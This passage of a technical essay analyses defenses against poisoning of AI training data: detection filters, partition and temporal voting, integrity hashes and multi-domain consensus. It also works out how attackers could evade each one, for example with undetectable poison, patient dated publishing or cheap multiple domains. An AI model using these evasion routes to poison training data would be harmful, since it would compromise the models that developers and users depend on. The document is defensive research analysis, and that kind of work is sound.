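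Some filters designed for poison have higher reported recall, though not on web-scale text. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for collections that combine pictures and text. Across 19 poisoned collections, it caught an average of 98.4% of the poison and removed 5.4% of the clean examples. The best of three rival filters averaged 46.9% recall and removed 23.0% of the clean examples. TraceGuard's recall never fell below 90%, but an attacker can choose the method the filter handles worst. At the average recall, the attacker would have to publish about 62 times as many poisoned examples as needed, but at 90% recall only ten times as many.

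*GradSentry* (2026) reports 100% recall in every setting it tested. The method examines each example's gradient, the adjustment the example would make to the model's weights, and was tested on fine-tuning rather than pretraining. A filter that catches all of 1,000 poisoned samples could still have a true miss rate as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who needed to get 250 documents past the filter would have to publish about 83,000. This estimate assumes that the attacker's poison resembles the test samples.

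*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) shows that filters can perform badly when the poison is of a different kind. The attack hides poison in benchmarks, which are standard tests for models, and in training data offered to improve benchmark scores. The researchers tested one existing filter that removes text a language model predicts poorly, and another that removes examples on which the model makes large errors. Both caught few of the poisoned examples at a false positive rate of 5%.

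The poisoned examples were easier to predict than the clean ones. For the filter based on errors, the researchers calculated the chance that a random poisoned example would look more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing would give 0.5, but the results were 0.029 on one task and 0.000 on two others, so the filter ranked the examples almost perfectly backwards. A defender who knew this could remove the most predictable examples instead, but would then miss documents full of random tokens. A filter's recall therefore applies only to the attacks it was tested on, and there is no guarantee that it will catch others equally well.

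### Poison that gives a filter nothing to find

Some harmful influence may leave no visible sign in the data. Subliminal learning is one example, and Banerjee and Aarne describe another, called Phantom Transfer. They report that a language model judge could not pick out the Phantom Transfer samples even when it had an exact description of the attack and the behavior it would cause. If a filter's recall is close to zero, N is close to d, and the filter adds almost nothing to the attacker's work.

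Banerjee and Aarne discuss Phantom Transfer as an attack on post-training data, which outsiders can rarely access, so these results don't show that anyone could do the same with an ordinary web page. A record of which model wrote each text gives some protection against subliminal learning, which works only between models that share a base model.

Banerjee and Aarne also suggest planting known malicious samples to see whether the filter catches them. This would reveal whether an intruder had replaced the filter with a weaker one, as would comparing the filter program with a reference hash. Neither check would reveal poison that the original filter could not recognize. They are more hopeful about a narrower problem, in which developers choose a behavior they fear, such as a model writing insecure code, and look for the training samples that would cause it.

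### Training separate models and taking a vote

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) proposed a defense that doesn't require anyone to recognize poison. It uses a hash function to sort the training examples into k groups, rather than to detect changes. For pictures, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values and used the remainder after dividing by k. The developer trains a separate classifier on each group, then classifies a new picture by running all k classifiers and taking the most common answer. Because an example's group depends only on the example itself, adding or removing one example changes one group and therefore at most one vote.

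Suppose class c wins with n_c votes, and n_c′ is the number of votes for a rival class c′. Ties go to the class with the lower number. The winner stays the same if the attacker adds and removes no more than

ρ = ⌊(n_c − max over c′ ≠ c of (n_c′ + 1[c′ < c])) / 2⌋

examples in total. The term 1[c′ < c] is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the outer brackets mean rounding down. The division by two is there because a corrupted classifier can take a vote from the winner and give it to the rival.

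Suppose 1,200 classifiers vote on a handwritten digit, with 1,000 votes for 7, 150 for 1 and the rest scattered. The bound is (1,000 − 151)/2, which rounds down to 424. If an attacker corrupts 424 classifiers so that they switch from 7 to 1, 7 still wins by 576 votes to 574. One more switch ties the vote at 575, and the tie goes to 1. Changing an existing training example counts as removing one and adding another, so the guarantee covers 212 altered pictures.

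Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The last column gives the number of added or removed examples at which half of the test images still had a correct and guaranteed answer:

| Dataset | Groups | Examples per group | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Poisoned examples tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
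| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| GTSRB | 50 | about 780 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |

The guarantee can never exceed half the number of groups, so a developer who wants more protection needs more groups. Each classifier then has less data to learn from. The vote makes up for weak classifiers on easy images such as digits, but on photographs, going from 50 groups to 250 reduced both accuracy and protection.

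The theorem guarantees only that the answer is the same as it would have been without the poison. The answer may still be wrong, and the data may still contain poison. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee extends to backdoors, provided that the trigger alone wouldn't fool classifiers trained on clean data.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) later strengthened the guarantees by using each example in several classifiers according to a fixed pattern, but the basic trade-off remains. If a classifier needs m examples to perform well, a dataset of M examples can supply only M/m separate voters, and an attacker can win the vote by corrupting about half of them. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that partition voting is within a constant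 factor of the best possible defense, but this depends on an unproven conjecture and on using the learning method that needs the fewest examples.

### Why a vote is hard to hold among language models

To guarantee an answer against 250 poisoned documents, a developer needs at least 500 voting models, even if they all agree. Dividing the 100 trillion tokens in Banerjee and Aarne's example among 500 models gives each one 200 billion, which is enough for 10 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. The developer would have 500 small models instead of one with 5 trillion parameters. The small models would cost less to train, but voting would be little use for a task that none of them could do.

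Language models also write open-ended text rather than choosing from a short list of labels. Two models rarely write the same paragraph, so a vote on whole answers would usually have no winner. The developer could hold a vote on each token, but the answer would then be only as secure as its closest vote, and in ordinary prose many votes would be nearly tied between equally good words. Voting is more practical for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether an agent should run a command.

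The theorem also requires that training on the same group always produces the same model. Levine and Feizi achieved this by sorting the examples and fixing the random numbers. Making training repeatable is much harder in a large run, and Banerjee and Aarne mention unrepeatable training as an obstacle to auditing models.

Finally, each poisoned document must affect only one voter. This fails if a language model rewrites a page into several new documents that fall into different groups, or if the developer starts every voter from the same pretrained model. In Levine and Feizi's variant for attackers who can change only labels, every classifier learns from all the pictures but from only its own group's labels. With 250 groups on CIFAR-10, this variant reached 90.33% accuracy and tolerated 124 changed labels, because the attacker could not change the pictures. A developer who makes 250 fine-tuned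 copies of one language model gets a similar benefit only if nobody has poisoned the pretraining data.

A vote among fewer models might still help in practice. The theorem allows for a single poisoned document corrupting a voter, but the gibberish attack failed with 100 documents and needed up to 250. If each of five models also took 250 documents to corrupt, the attacker would have to get 250 into each of three groups, or 750 in total. If the developer kept the sorting rule secret, the attacker could not choose the groups and would need about 1,250. Nobody has tested this, and it would only multiply the number of documents needed by three to five.

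Banerjee and Aarne suggest something similar when they advise governments to buy AI systems from several developers and use them to check one another. This protects against an intruder at one company, but less so against poisoned web pages, because the companies may all have trained on the same pages.

### Limiting an attack by its dates

Any bound on the number of poisoned examples is of little use if the attacker can keep publishing more. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, therefore measure an attack by time. They give every example a birth date, the time at which it became available for collection. The earliness of an attack is the time from its first poisoned example to the end of data collection:

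earliness = t_end − t_first + 1.

Its duration is the time from the first poisoned example to the last:

duration = t_last − t_first + 1.

Neither depends on how many examples the attacker poisons in that time.

Temporal aggregation trains a new classifier in each period on data from the last n periods, and the latest k classifiers vote. Suppose a period is one month, n is 1, and k is 24. An attack that began eight months ago can have affected only the latest eight classifiers. If all 24 would have agreed without the attack, the 16 older ones still outvote those eight, however many examples the attacker published. The vote holds for attacks that began up to 11 months ago, because they leave at least 13 classifiers unaffected.

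A bound on duration works similarly, but the attack may have happened at any point in the two years. An attack that lasted τ periods can affect up to τ + n − 1 classifiers. If n is three months, a single month of poison can affect three classifiers, so shorter training windows give better protection.

Wang and Feizi tested this by sorting 191,939 HuffPost headlines from 2012 to 2017 into 41 categories. With monthly classifiers and 24 voters, they could guarantee the answers for a sizable share of the headlines against attacks that began no more than 8 to 11 months earlier or lasted no more than 6 to 9 months. Accuracy was slightly lower than the 54.09% achieved by a single classifier trained on the latest month. All the classifiers used RoBERTa, an existing language model, to turn headlines into numbers. The guarantee therefore holds only if nobody had poisoned RoBERTa, whose training data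 was outside the monthly scheme.

### Integrity as an ingredient

The whole argument depends on Wang and Feizi's assumption that an attacker cannot set a birth date directly, so no poisoned example can have a date from before the attack began. An integrity check can help a trainer satisfy this assumption.

Suppose an attacker starts work in June 2026 by buying an expired domain and replacing a page that a curator first saw in March 2025. If the trainer downloads the page now and files it under March 2025, the new poison enters the training data of an old classifier, and the guarantee fails. But if the curator hashed the page in March 2025, the trainer finds a mismatch and can discard the page or file it under June 2026. A date printed on the page would not help, because the site's owner can write any date there. The curator could also enter the hash in a transparency log, which would expose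 an attempt to backdate an entry.

The matching hash shows that the 2025 page existed in this form by March 2025, so an attacker who started later cannot have written it. It still doesn't show that the page is benign. Together, the hash and the vote support the conclusion that a recent attacker cannot change a particular answer, however many pages he publishes. Integrity is therefore one premise of a guarantee about poison, along with the vote and a limit on how long the attack has lasted.

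A patient attacker can get around this defense by violating that last premise. Someone who has owned a website for years can publish a few poisoned pages every month, all with accurate dates and matching hashes. With 24 voters, the attacker needs to corrupt 13 for a majority. If each took 250 documents, that would be 3,250 documents over 13 months, far fewer than the attacker would need to get past a filter with 99% recall.

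The developer could respond by adding older voters, which reduced accuracy only slightly in the main experiment. The attacker would have to wait longer, but the attack would still be possible. The delay has some value because it gives other people more time to discover the poison. Wang and Feizi make this point about filters, which would have more data to examine before an attack succeeded. The extra time helps little if the poison looks harmless.

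### Accepting only what many sites publish

Carlini and colleagues raise the idea of trusting only image-caption pairs that recur on many websites. An attacker would then have to poison enough sites to create the appearance of agreement. The researchers compare this to the problem of reaching consensus in a blockchain and leave the details to future work.

The idea can be tried on some of the cases already described. Suppose a curator accepts a text, or a picture with its caption, only if at least five domains carry it:

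| Material | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A poisoned tutorial on its author's own site | Rejected | One domain carries it |
| An honest tutorial on its author's own site | Rejected | One domain carries it |
| Poison Fountain's output | Mostly rejected | The text changes with every request |
| A replaced picture beside an existing caption | Rejected | The new pair appears on one domain |
| The same false comment on 4,000 blogs | Accepted | Thousands of domains carry it |
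| An article that the Pravda network copies to its sites | Accepted | Far more than five domains carry it |
| A false Wikipedia edit that several mirror sites copy | Accepted | The mirrors count as separate sources |

The rule stops an attacker who controls a single site, but only by rejecting almost everything original. It favors easily copied material, including press releases, spam and propaganda. It also conflicts with deduplication, which curators normally use to reduce repeated text.

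An attacker who owns many sites can pass the test cheaply. If a domain costs $10 a year, five cost $50, and he can reuse them for every poisoned document. To get 250 documents accepted, he would publish each one on all five sites, for a total of 1,250 pages. Requiring 100 domains would raise his cost to $1,000 but exclude nearly all honest writers. An attacker who posts his text in comments on other people's sites might pay nothing.

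The sources must be independent, and counting domains cannot establish that. A curator could look for shared owners, servers or registration dates, but an attacker can vary all of these. The curator could also require dated hashes showing that all five sites had carried the text for at least a year. An attacker could not meet this requirement by buying old domains, because the text on them would be new. But an attacker who had published the same text on five sites a year earlier would still pass.

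Counting sites may be more useful for dividing the data. If a developer using partition voting assigned whole domains to groups, rather than single documents, the owner of one domain could corrupt only one voter, even with a million pages. The bound would then apply to the number of domains an attacker could use, and honest writers' work would stay in the data. But the developer would need accurate records of where each page came from, and a spammer who commented on hundreds of other people's blogs could still reach hundreds of voters.
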